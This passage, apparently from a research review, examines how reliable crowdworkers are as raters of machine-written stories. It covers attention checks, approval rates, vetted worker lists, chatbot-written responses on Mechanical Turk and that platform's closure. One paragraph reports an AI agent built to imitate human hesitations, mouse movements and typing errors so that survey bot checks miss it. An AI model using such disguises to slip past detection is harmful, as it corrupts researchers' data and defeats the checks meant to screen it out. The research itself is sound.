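| 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

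The machine does worse as the readers become more expert, but the human writers also become much better, so the table can't separate the effect of the readers from that of the stories. Business students might also have preferred a *New Yorker* story to GPT-3.5's. Chakrabarty and colleagues' design separates the two effects and shows a smaller but still large difference between readers. The prompted models won 27% of trained writers' choices and 57% of general readers'.

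### Asking the same reader twice

The agreement figures in all these studies compare readers with one another. A better way to tell taste from noise is to show each reader some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Readers with settled tastes should repeat their choices more often than readers who were guessing.

The 62% example shows why this is more informative than kappa. Two groups of readers could both choose the machine's passage 62% of the time for different reasons. In the first, everyone is guessing, with a slight pull towards the machine's passage. In the second, 62% of the readers like the machine's kind of prose and always choose it, while the other 38% dislike it and always choose the human passage.

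| Group | Share choosing the machine | Two different readers agree | The same reader repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses with a slight pull | 62% | 53% | 53% |
| Everyone has a fixed taste | 62% | 53% | 100% |

Both groups have the same overall result and a group-wide kappa of zero, so neither figure can distinguish them. Comparing readers two at a time could, because any two readers in the second group would agree on every pair or on none, but the two must have judged many of the same pairs. Asking readers to repeat their choices doesn't require this overlap, because it tests each reader alone. Real readers would fall somewhere between the two groups. If they made the same choice 80% of the time when asked again, each reader's kappa with themselves would be (0.80 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529), or 0.58, by the usual formula. That would mean general readers had fairly stable preferences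 that differed from person to person, which is what people who defend their judgements believe.

Researchers who show readers the same pair twice would need to swap the left and right positions, because a reader who always clicks on the left would otherwise seem perfectly consistent. They would also need to leave enough time for people to forget their first answers, and mix the repeated pairs with new ones. Some changed answers would not be errors, since a careful reader may choose either of two equally good passages.

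Trained writers should take the same test, since experts are not perfectly consistent either. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study changed their earlier mark in about 20% of the disputed cases they reviewed. If trained writers repeated 90% of their choices and general readers 60%, much of the general readers' disagreement would be noise. If both groups repeated 85%, the difference between them would come from stable preferences, not careless guessing by general readers.

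Having 100 general readers repeat ten comparisons each would cost only $1,250 before fees, at five minutes per comparison and $15 an hour.

A repeat test can't separate taste from a consistent mistake, because a reader who always skims and picks the smoother passage would repeat their choice. As a third step, researchers could show each reader a specific objection to the passage they chose, such as a trained writer's complaint about the spaghetti noodle, and ask them to choose again. Someone who changes their mind probably missed something the first time.

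Some people would change their answer just because an expert seemed to expect it. Researchers could measure this by giving other readers an equally confident but unfounded objection, for example that a passage changes tense when it doesn't. If many more readers changed their answer after a real objection than after a false one, general readers' preference for machine prose would be partly a mistake that closer reading corrects. If few or none changed their answer after a real objection, the preference would be hard to explain as anything but taste.

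## Do qualification filters and attention checks find reliable raters?

Researchers usually try to screen out careless raters before collecting ratings. They may require a good record on the platform, include questions with known answers, run a trial task, or recruit from a list of workers that a company has vetted. Some of these screens remove many people who aren't reading, but the most familiar one, a minimum approval rate, removes few. There is little evidence that any screen finds people who judge text well.

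### Why a good approval rate means so little

A requester who demands a high approval rate relies on earlier requesters having rejected careless work, but they rarely did. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers who used CloudResearch's tools to run studies on Mechanical Turk rejected only 0.5% of 40 million submissions. Of these researchers, 49% had never rejected a submission and another 38% had rejected less than 1%.

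Hauser and colleagues estimate that 8% to 12% of survey responses are usually poor. So even if every rejection was deserved, requesters rejected at most one in 16 bad submissions. If each bad submission was equally likely to be rejected, a worker who did every task carelessly would keep an approval rate of at least 94%, and one who was careless half the time would keep at least 97%. Both would pass the 90% threshold that Karpinska and colleagues tested.

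Researchers have practical reasons not to reject work. Many university ethics boards forbid them to withhold promised pay, checking submissions takes time, and a rejection may punish someone who did their best. Because academics usually have to pay everyone, as *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out, accounts that produce bad data can keep a clean record. A researcher who rejects careless work bears all the trouble, while the benefit goes to whoever would have hired that worker next.

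Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or higher, but this may be somewhat too high. In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 4,000 people from several platforms in two rounds. In the first round, which had no filters, the Mechanical Turk workers reported an average approval rate of 90.5%. If 95% of them had a rate of at least 98%, the average would have been at least 93.1%. Workers' own reports may be inaccurate, though. The median was also 98%, so a typical worker did have a nearly perfect record.

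More than half of these workers failed at least one of two attention checks. In the second round, workers with higher approval rates gave slightly better answers, although, according to the paper's abstract, approval ratings did not predict quality. In 2014, Peer found that workers with high approval rates were careful enough not to need attention checks. By 2021, he and his colleagues no longer thought a high rate was sufficient.

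### Experience, country and Masters status

Requiring a minimum number of approved tasks selects workers who have stayed on the platform and learned how tasks work, but they have also seen many attention checks. The requirement can also drastically shrink the pool. Hauser and colleagues found that fewer than 3,500 workers on all of Mechanical Turk had both a 99% approval rate and 1,000 completed tasks, so researchers who required both were drawing on the same few thousand people.

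That record doesn't guarantee attention either. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) set almost exactly these requirements in *A Needle in a Haystack* and admitted only workers in the United States. Of the first 200 participants, 62 failed a check that told them in highlighted text which answers to select.

A country filter is meant to ensure that raters know the language, but it only checks where a worker appears to be. Workers elsewhere can get past it with a virtual private network, which makes their connection seem to come from another country. Peer and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% to 10% of a sample limited to the United States may live abroad.

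To catch such workers, Hauser and colleagues asked, "Does the moon ever need a haircut?" Anyone who searched for the question on Google would find horoscope advice on when to cut their hair. About 92% of workers who had passed the usual filters answered sensibly, but only about 60% of them correctly described three simple pictures. Filtering workers by country seemed to help on some days in Karpinska's study, but it can't ensure that a rater reads English well.

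Amazon charged extra for Masters, workers it picked with a statistical model. If that model relied on requesters' approvals, the Masters qualification had the same weakness as the approval rate. Meister and colleagues, whose raters put GPT-2 level with the human writers, recruited only Masters. They also gave the raters definitions and examples for each criterion, mixed human-written stories with the generated ones, and threw out responses that failed an attention check. Even with all these precautions, they did not reproduce the gap between GPT-2 and human writers that other studies found. This doesn't show that Masters were no better than other workers, because no other workers rated the same stories.

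### Checks that workers have learned to pass

Attention checks come in two common forms. One is a paragraph that looks like an ordinary question but contains an instruction to give a particular answer. The other is an absurd statement in a list of normal ones, such as "When watching TV, I had a fatal heart attack", to which an attentive person must answer "never".

These checks identify some careless people. Peer and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking, in which some statements reversed the meaning of others, so a worker who agreed with everything would contradict themselves. Among Mechanical Turk workers who passed both checks, internal consistency (which would be 1 if the answers fitted together perfectly) was 0.94. Among those who failed a check it was −0.12, so their answers did not fit together at all.

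But experienced workers can learn to spot the checks. Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025), in *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, surveyed 429 Mechanical Turk workers in February 2024 using three familiar checks and a rarer test, the infrequency scale. The scale has 11 items that attentive people seldom answer in an unusual way. Scores run from 0 to 44, and anything above 11.5 counts as inattentive. Random answers would average about 22.

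The Mechanical Turk workers averaged 20.8 on the scale, and 94.9% of them failed it, compared with 2.8% of participants from Prolific. Most of the Mechanical Turk workers, 76.7%, failed the scale even though they had passed at least two of the three familiar checks. At least 94% of the workers who passed two or more checks were inattentive by this measure, as were at least 89% of those who passed all three.

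The workers' other answers support the scale, though it could be too strict. Their answers to a questionnaire like Peer's had an internal consistency of 0.07, compared with 0.89 for Prolific participants. Esch and colleagues filtered only by country, so workers with good records might have done better.

An attention check shows at most that the worker read the check. A worker rating a story can look for the sentence that doesn't belong, respond to it correctly and skim everything else. Software, including language models, can also pass many checks.

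Comprehension tests remove people who don't understand the task. Peer and colleagues asked people to restate the instructions for two tasks in their own words, and in the first round 42% of Mechanical Turk workers restated both correctly, compared with 81% of Prolific participants. But passing doesn't show how carefully someone will rate the fiftieth story, or whether they know what makes a story good. Even Pang's careful readers agreed little on matters of opinion.

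### Lists of vetted workers

Because rejections are rare, CloudResearch kept its own records on workers. Researchers could bar a worker from their future studies without refusing payment, and the company looked for workers barred by several researchers. It also gave workers a changing set of tests and looked for technical signs of fraud, such as connections from suspicious places. By 2022 it had vetted about 165,000 workers and blocked about 65,000 of them.

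Hauser and colleagues compared 300 approved workers, 300 blocked ones and 300 from an open sample with the usual filters (a 95% approval rate, at least 100 completed tasks and a location in the United States).

| Measure | Approved | Open sample | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
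| Would pay an implausible price for a soda (over $20) | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers after being told not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |

The list separated the groups clearly, but the attention checks did so less well. Blocked workers passed three out of four checks on average, so a researcher who allowed one failure would have kept many of them.

The researchers also tested how careless answers affect a comparison. They gave each person one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you sacrifice one. People are usually more willing to do so by pulling a lever than by pushing a bystander in front of the trolley. The difference in willingness between the two versions was 62 percentage points among approved workers, 43 in the open sample and 21 among blocked workers. Inattentive raters would shrink the difference between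 two story-writing programs in the same way, because their answers hardly depend on the text.

Most of the researchers on this study worked for CloudResearch, which was selling access to the approved group. The company had also used similar tests to choose the approved workers, so they were likely to do well on these.

In their second round, Peer and colleagues recruited participants both directly on Mechanical Turk and through CloudResearch, which drew on the same pool. They set the same minimum approval rate and number of tasks for both groups. The main difference was that they also used CloudResearch's block list. The CloudResearch group averaged 5.78 on an overall score from 0 to 7, compared with 4.55 for the group recruited directly. In the first round, without the block list or any other filter, the two groups had scored about the same. The block list therefore probably caused most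 of the gap, although six months separated the rounds.

In the second round of *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Prolific participants scored 5.87. Three of the five people who wrote the paper worked at Prolific, an interest that *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) raises in questioning an earlier version. An erratum corrects an error in how the second round measured dishonesty, which affected the overall scores but not the conclusions. The ranking also has support from outside Prolific. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), who all worked at universities, found in *Data quality in online human-subjects research* that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch passed more attention checks than those from Mechanical Turk.

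All these studies measured whether people read, followed instructions and told the truth, but none tested whether approved workers were better at judging a piece of writing.

### A trial task for judging text

Zhang and colleagues addressed that question more directly by testing workers on the kind of judgement they wanted, which was rating summaries of documents. They put 200 workers through several stages.

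The workers studied definitions and examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and then judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary was coherent and whether it was faithful to the document. The researchers compared these answers with their own and passed anyone who made at most one mistake. Those who passed could take a longer trial of about an hour, in which they rated 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well each captured the important information.

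| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Began the test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Passed the test on judging summaries | 26 |
| Began the longer trial | 19 |
| Finished the longer trial | 12 |

Many workers dropped out for reasons unrelated to ability. Seven of the 26 never began the longer trial, and another seven gave up during it. Pay may also have mattered, since the first test paid $1, or about $2 an hour. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who remained. Even so, one of the 12 had submitted most ratings in less time than it takes to read the document.

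The researchers then asked the 12 workers to do a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries, and eight finished it. For comparison, 276 other workers with the same basic record did the task without taking any of the tests. The table shows how much the workers in each group agreed with one another and how closely their ratings followed those of experts on a sample of 50 questions.

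| Raters | Agreement with one another (alpha) | Correlation with experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with basic filters only | 0.08 | Not reported |
| Workers who passed every stage | 0.53 | 0.03 (−0.61 to 0.65) |
| Workers recruited through CloudResearch | 0.51 | 0.08 (−0.58 to 0.67) |
| GPT-4 | Not applicable | 0.83 (0.41 to 0.96) |

Screening greatly increased agreement among the workers, but the measured correlation between their ratings and the experts' was close to zero. The intervals are about as wide as ten independent items would produce, and the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The result therefore doesn't establish that the screened workers judged badly, though their agreement with each other gave no assurance that they were right. GPT-4's ratings correlated highly with the experts', which suggests that the experts' ratings contained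 a pattern other raters could have matched.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the unscreened ratings more reliable by filtering them afterwards. Keeping only workers who had spent at least the expected reading time and had done three or more tasks hardly changed alpha. A statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from everyone's answers raised alpha to 0.75 at its strictest setting, but only by discarding over 92% of the workers. This left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings.

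CloudResearch's list produced nearly the same agreement as the custom tests. It cost slightly more per worker ($31 against $27), but the researcher did not have to design a test.

### Planted questions and the missing answer key

A planted question can test judgement more directly than an attention check if it looks like the real task and has a clear answer. Mori, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *COMPASS*, describe a 2019 study by Ippolito and colleagues on story infilling, in which a program writes the missing middle of a story. The researchers planted one such question among every 11 that Mechanical Turk workers answered. The workers did little better than chance on it.

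That result is a good reason to distrust the workers' other ten answers. As with guesses about authorship, though, a score near chance doesn't show whether the workers were careless or couldn't see the answer. Dropping everyone who fails removes both kinds of rater, which may be all a researcher needs, but it becomes expensive when almost everyone fails.

Some researchers gave up on screening crowdworkers. The team that built *RankGen* (2022), a program that ranks possible continuations of a text, cited the poor quality of Mechanical Turk ratings and instead hired freelancers with experience in writing, teaching or editing, at about $25 an hour.

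Screening raters for skill is harder with stories than with summaries because stories have no agreed set of right answers. Researchers can plant a contradiction and check whether a rater notices it, which would identify people who follow a plot. But if they write their own answer key for how enjoyable or original stories are, they will select people who share their taste. These raters will agree with each other more, as Zhang's workers did, but their ratings may be no closer to what other readers think.

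Filters also don't teach raters how to use the rating scale. Karpinska's workers learned this by seeing human and GPT-2 stories side by side, with the entry requirements unchanged.

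## Has the crowd workforce become less reliable?

The quality of data from Mechanical Turk began to fall around 2018, and by 2025 chatbots seem to have written much of the text its workers submitted. Participants from Prolific and CloudResearch have done much better in side-by-side tests. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys, not from ratings of stories.

### The drop in 2018

Early studies of Mechanical Turk were encouraging. Douglas and colleagues cite one in which workers answered personality questionnaires almost exactly as consistently as people tested in person, even when they were paid one cent.

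In mid-2018, researchers began to see many more nonsensical responses, and many blamed bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* cites two papers that documented the increase, by Chmielewski and Kucker and by Kennedy and colleagues. Chmielewski and Kucker gave workers a personality questionnaire in several waves over four years and found that incoherent comments, contradictory answers, and claims of impossible experiences became more common. Because they used the same questionnaire each time, the change must have come from who was answering or how carefully they answered.

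During the pandemic, Mechanical Turk workers also became less attentive, according to researchers who compared early 2020 with the following year. Douglas and colleagues report that new workers had less experience with surveys and gave less thoughtful answers.

Karpinska and colleagues published their story ratings in 2021, and Clark and colleagues published their guessing test the same year. Both teams therefore probably hired workers from a pool that had already become less reliable, and some of the carelessness they found may be specific to Mechanical Turk in those years.

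### One survey on five platforms

Douglas and colleagues gave the same eight-minute survey to about 500 people from each of five sources: Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch's list of approved Mechanical Turk workers, Prolific, Qualtrics (a survey company that finds participants through other panels), and psychology students who earned course credit. The table gives the percentage of people who met each standard.

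| Standard | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "strongly agree" when told to | 94% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Remembered a colour named in the consent form | 76% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| Did not claim a type of colour-blindness that doesn't exist | 89% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Left a sensible comment or none | 82% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
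| Had a location that nobody else shared | 53% | 90% | 90% | 89% | Not used |
| Did not mark their own data as low quality | 54% | 80% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| Counted as high quality overall | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |
| Cost per high-quality person | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |

Participants counted as high quality if they failed at most one of five attention checks and met every other standard, including some not shown in the table. Of the 500 Mechanical Turk workers, 132 qualified. The survey cost $575 on Mechanical Turk and $640 on Prolific, so Mechanical Turk was cheaper per participant but more than twice as expensive per high-quality participant.

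The 26% figure is probably too harsh, because it depends heavily on two standards that careful people could fail. Two members of one household may share a location, and a worker who admits to having been distracted may be more honest than one who doesn't.

But Mechanical Turk workers also did badly on tests that avoid these problems. Participants watched a 75-second video and later chose its description from three options. Prolific participants were right 83% of the time and Mechanical Turk workers 52%. Random guesses would be right 33% of the time, so if everyone who had forgotten the video guessed, about 75% of the Prolific group remembered it and only 28% of the Mechanical Turk group. The researchers also asked one opinion question twice, 21 questions apart. The correlation between the two answers was 0.87 on Prolific and 0.54 on Mechanical Turk.

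CloudResearch's good results show that Mechanical Turk still had plenty of careful workers, but an ordinary task reached too few of them.

A single survey can't show a decline, but the personality questions allow a rough comparison with the early studies. On all five traits, the Mechanical Turk workers' answers were less consistent than the published norm (0.65 to 0.75, against 0.77 to 0.86). Some of the apparent decline may be due to a harder questionnaire, because Douglas and colleagues used as many reversed statements as ordinary ones and some earlier questionnaires did not.

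### Bots or people?

Webb and Tangney claimed in 2022 that less than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2024 reply by Cuskley and Sulik, who objected that Webb and Tangney had used the platform's raw data without basic quality checks, counted people who never finished, and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. People often fail these checks too, especially in long, dull surveys that pay badly. Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform.

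Between 2018 and 2023, Jaffe, Litman and colleagues (2026) ran studies to find out who the bad respondents were. They showed workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. Of the workers with a record of poor data, 96% chose the Indian name. These workers also tended to answer "yes", and their guesses at the height of Everest shifted with a number they had just seen, as people's guesses do. The team then met some of them on video calls, and found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale.

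Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against such respondents. The video calls are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a bot would never join one. The vocabulary test doesn't have that flaw. Together, the test and the human-like errors are good evidence that most of the "bots" of those years were people abroad, often with limited English, who wanted the money. For ratings of English stories, such respondents are at least as serious a problem as actual bots.

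Since then, AI agents, programs that can complete a whole survey unaided, have reopened the question. Westwood built one in 2025 that imitated hesitations, mouse movements and typing errors, and it got past the usual defences. Litman replies that an agent completing its maker's own survey is far from proof that one could get into a commercial platform undetected. A 2026 preprint by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gives the first figures on how often respondents from commercial platforms fail tests for AI. People known to be human failed about 2% of the time, compared with 6% for respondents from Prolific, 10% for those from CloudResearch and 40% for those from Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures may have come from people using a chatbot for help, rather than from bots or ordinary carelessness.

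### Summaries that workers didn't write

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first well-known estimate of how many workers were doing this. Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

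The researchers trained a classifier to detect machine text, using summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It was right 99% of the time on examples it hadn't seen. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as ChatGPT's when the threshold was "more likely than not", and 15 (33%) when the threshold was near certainty.

The "33% to 46%" that people quote is the range between those two settings. Including the uncertainty from having only 46 summaries widens it to between 20% and 61%.

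The researchers also recorded copying and pasting. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five human. This is a weak check, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one human summary in five would still label all five correctly about a third of the time. A better check is the 13 cases in which a worker pasted in text that shared little with the original abstract. The classifier attributed ten of those to ChatGPT.

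The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) used the upper figure to claim that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI for their tasks. The study can't support that claim because it covered only summarising, which is slow for a person and easy for ChatGPT. Workers have less reason to use a chatbot when rating stories, since clicking four numbers is quicker than pasting in the story.

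### The same survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk. Everyone was supposed to be in the United States, had an approval rate above 98% and earned $1.25. Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group of using a chatbot.

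The researchers flagged people for suspected AI use mainly by recording what each person copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once for every question that needed a written answer, since that person could have given a chatbot a screenshot instead of copied text. A third sign was leftover text from a chatbot's menu, such as "Ask ChatGPT". The researchers also asked people whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Nobody on Prolific said yes, but 19 of the 49 people on Mechanical Turk did, and 17 of those had already been flagged for pasting.

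The rules would wrongly flag someone who writes every answer in a word processor, and miss someone who retypes a chatbot's reply. Xu and Malkin had no way to find out who had used a chatbot.

These groups are small, so the figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3% to 19% for 4 flagged people out of 50, and 71% to 91% for 41 out of 49. The two ranges are so far apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

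The calculation assumes that the respondents were independent, but on Mechanical Turk they may not have been. Twenty of the 49 (40.8%) had internet addresses that matched in the first three of their four parts, which often means the same local network. Nobody on Prolific did. A few people running many accounts could have supplied much of the sample. Even if all 20 were among those Xu and Malkin flagged, excluding them would leave 21 flagged respondents out of 29, or 72%.

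One multiple-choice question checked whether people had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, but only 67% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. The suspected users probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. If so, their story ratings would mostly have been careless too.

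The suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A minimum-time cut-off like Karpinska's 40 seconds may therefore miss many of them.

Attempts to stop chatbot use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers and estimated that at least 27.5% still used a chatbot. In the same group, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about personal data. On Prolific, they asked 50 people to promise not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, but a fall from four people to none could easily be due to chance.

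Chatbot use on Prolific may also be more common than Xu and Malkin's 8% suggests. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models for written answers. That survey asked about people's habits, while Xu and Malkin tried to detect use in one short task, so both figures could be right.

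### What researchers have noticed

Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 155 who took part, 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those 100 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. Among people with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. They may have run more studies or be better at spotting such answers.

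The 44 relied mostly on two signs, a style that sounded like AI and unusually fast work, and 28 of them mentioned each one. Xu and Malkin's result casts doubt on speed as a sign, and most readers lack the skill to recognize AI writing by its style.

Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Ten had expected the problem but done nothing, and five of those ten were unsure what precautions to take. These five are the "half" mentioned in the paper's summary. Six researchers kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in this survey.

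### Random clicks and pasted stories

Workers who click at random add noise to the ratings, but workers who paste two stories into the same chatbot and report its choice all add much the same bias toward the stories it tends to pick.

Suppose careful readers prefer program A's story to program B's 70% of the time, whichever pair they see. Now suppose half of these readers are replaced, either by people who click at random or by people who all paste the stories into one chatbot. The chatbot gives everyone the same answer and prefers A's story in only 20% of pairs.

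| Raters | Share choosing A | Two raters agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 70% | 58% | 0 |
| Half click at random | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Half use the same chatbot | 45% | 58.5% | 0.16 |

The random clickers shrink A's lead, but the chatbot users make B the winner. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would only make the wrong result look more certain. Raw agreement hardly changes from the first row to the last, and kappa goes up because the chatbot users always agree with one another, so neither measure would reveal the problem.

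The 20% figure is hypothetical, and a chatbot that judged text well would distort the ratings less. But a chatbot's judgments may well differ from careful readers', as GPT-4's differed from the graduates' in Wu and Aji's experiment.

Researchers often drop workers who disagree with the others, but when some workers paste in chatbot answers, this check can remove honest workers instead. To measure the problem, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, used real data from Prolific workers who had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. They then tested how often each method of scoring workers ranked a genuine worker above a cheat, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

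Counting how often each worker agreed with the others scored 65% on average at telling cheats from real workers. In the worst tenth of the trials it scored 40% or less, rating the cheats as more reliable than the real workers. A better-known statistical method, which estimates each worker's error rate from everyone's answers, did about as badly.

Their own method averaged 85%. The researcher first has a language model answer the same questions as the workers, then groups the questions to which the model gave the same answer. Within each group, the method checks whether two workers agree more often on the same question than on two different questions. Workers who read the texts should agree more on the same question, because they respond to things the model's answer doesn't capture. Workers who copied the model give much the same answer throughout the group, so they agree about as often on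 different questions as on the same one.

The method works best when the researcher picks the same model as the cheating workers, but in practice it is hard to know which model they used. The researchers who tested it also simulated the cheating, and they had to treat all the original workers as honest. Nobody seems to have tried the method on ratings of stories.

When workers only give a 1-to-5 rating, random or careless clicking is still a more likely problem than chatbot use, because it takes less effort than pasting the text into a chatbot. This no longer holds when workers must explain each rating. Explanations used to be a good way to make workers read the text, but writing them is now the part of the task that chatbots do best.

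### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*. In late August, the company announced that the platform would close on 30 September. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on the platform for full-time work, reports that only some users saw the notice at first, that most workers she met heard the news from one another, and that Amazon's email followed on 27 August.

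Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that the closure went ahead on the announced date. Companies also lost access to Mechanical Turk workers through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services they used to label data and to have people check a model's output.

Amazon gave no reason beyond "an assessment", and nothing it has published supports blaming the quality of the data. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, told CNBC that Amazon had put fewer resources into the platform while rivals grew, and that many workers had already left for those rivals.

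Academic studies now recruit mainly through Prolific and CloudResearch. In Velutharambath's survey, more researchers had used Prolific (53%) than Mechanical Turk (47%). CloudResearch had begun moving customers from its list of approved Mechanical Turk workers to Connect, a platform with its own participants. AI companies tend to use firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and vet people for them.

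Prolific's good results in 2023 and 2025 reflect the people who were using it then, and its pool has changed abruptly before. In July 2021, a blogger recommended the site to an audience of mostly young women as a way to make money, and so many joined that they distorted researchers' samples. Some of Mechanical Turk's former workers, careful and careless, will presumably join Prolific, and no published comparison yet covers the months since Mechanical Turk closed.

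## Are many cheap ratings worth more than a few expert ones?

When several people rate the same story, some of their errors cancel out, so the average of a few careless ratings can be as accurate as one careful rating. This is the main argument for using crowdworkers. Averaging works well for simple tasks with clear answers, but less well for stories and summaries, because it can't remove errors the workers share. The savings are also smaller than they used to be. An expert rating now costs perhaps two or three times as much as a crowdworker's, and a few experts are often better value.

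### Four workers to one expert

The best-known case for crowd ratings is *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), in which Mechanical Turk workers repeated five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, ten workers scored each of 100 news headlines for six emotions, from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative it was overall, from −100 to 100.

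The researchers measured the quality of a set of scores by its correlation with the average of five experts' scores. They averaged the scores of two workers, then three, and so on up to ten, and noted how many workers it took to match a single expert.

| Score | One expert | Ten workers, averaged | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
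| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | More than 10 |

Over all seven scores, it took four workers on average to match one expert. The crowd also did well on the other tasks. Ten workers voted on which of three meanings "president" had in 177 passages, and their vote differed from the experts' answer only once, when the experts' answer turned out to be wrong.

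The researchers also trained a simple program to predict the emotions in new headlines. For five of the seven scores, the program did better when trained on one worker's label per headline than on one expert's labels. Snow and colleagues suggest that this is because every rater has a personal bias. One expert's bias affects all of that expert's labels, while labels from several workers mix many biases. The same argument applies to stories, where a single expert's taste could decide every score.

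The 7,000 emotion scores cost $2.00 in total. Since it took four workers to match one expert, the researchers calculated that a dollar bought at least 875 labels of expert quality. But the labels were cheap largely because the pay was very low. If workers gave all seven scores for a headline at once, the $2.00 paid for 1,000 readings, and a worker who spent ten seconds on each would have earned about 72 cents an hour.

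These tasks were also much easier than rating a story. Workers can read a headline in a few seconds, so they have little reason to skim it, and experts mostly agree on what "president" means in a given sentence.

### When voting helps

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out how much a majority vote improves on a single answer. Suppose each of three workers answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

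probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The same reasoning extends to any odd number of workers.

| Each worker is right | Three workers | Five workers | Eleven workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Voting improves the answer only if each worker is right more than half the time. If workers are guessing, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single worker, and if they are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate.

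Voting can also be worse than asking one good rater. Sheng and colleagues consider three workers who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. Their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best worker alone.

The calculation assumes that a worker is equally accurate on every item. This is unlikely with stories, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose workers judge 80 of every 100 stories correctly 85% of the time. In the other 20 stories, smooth prose hides a broken plot, and workers judge them correctly only 10% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 70%, and by the table's figures, eleven of them together would reach 92%. They would reach only 80%, because they would get nearly all of the 80 stories right and nearly all of the other 20 wrong. Adding more workers would not raise it further.

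### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote counts everyone equally, even though some workers are much better than others. If a researcher knows how accurate each worker is, the best way to combine yes-or-no answers is to give each worker a weight of

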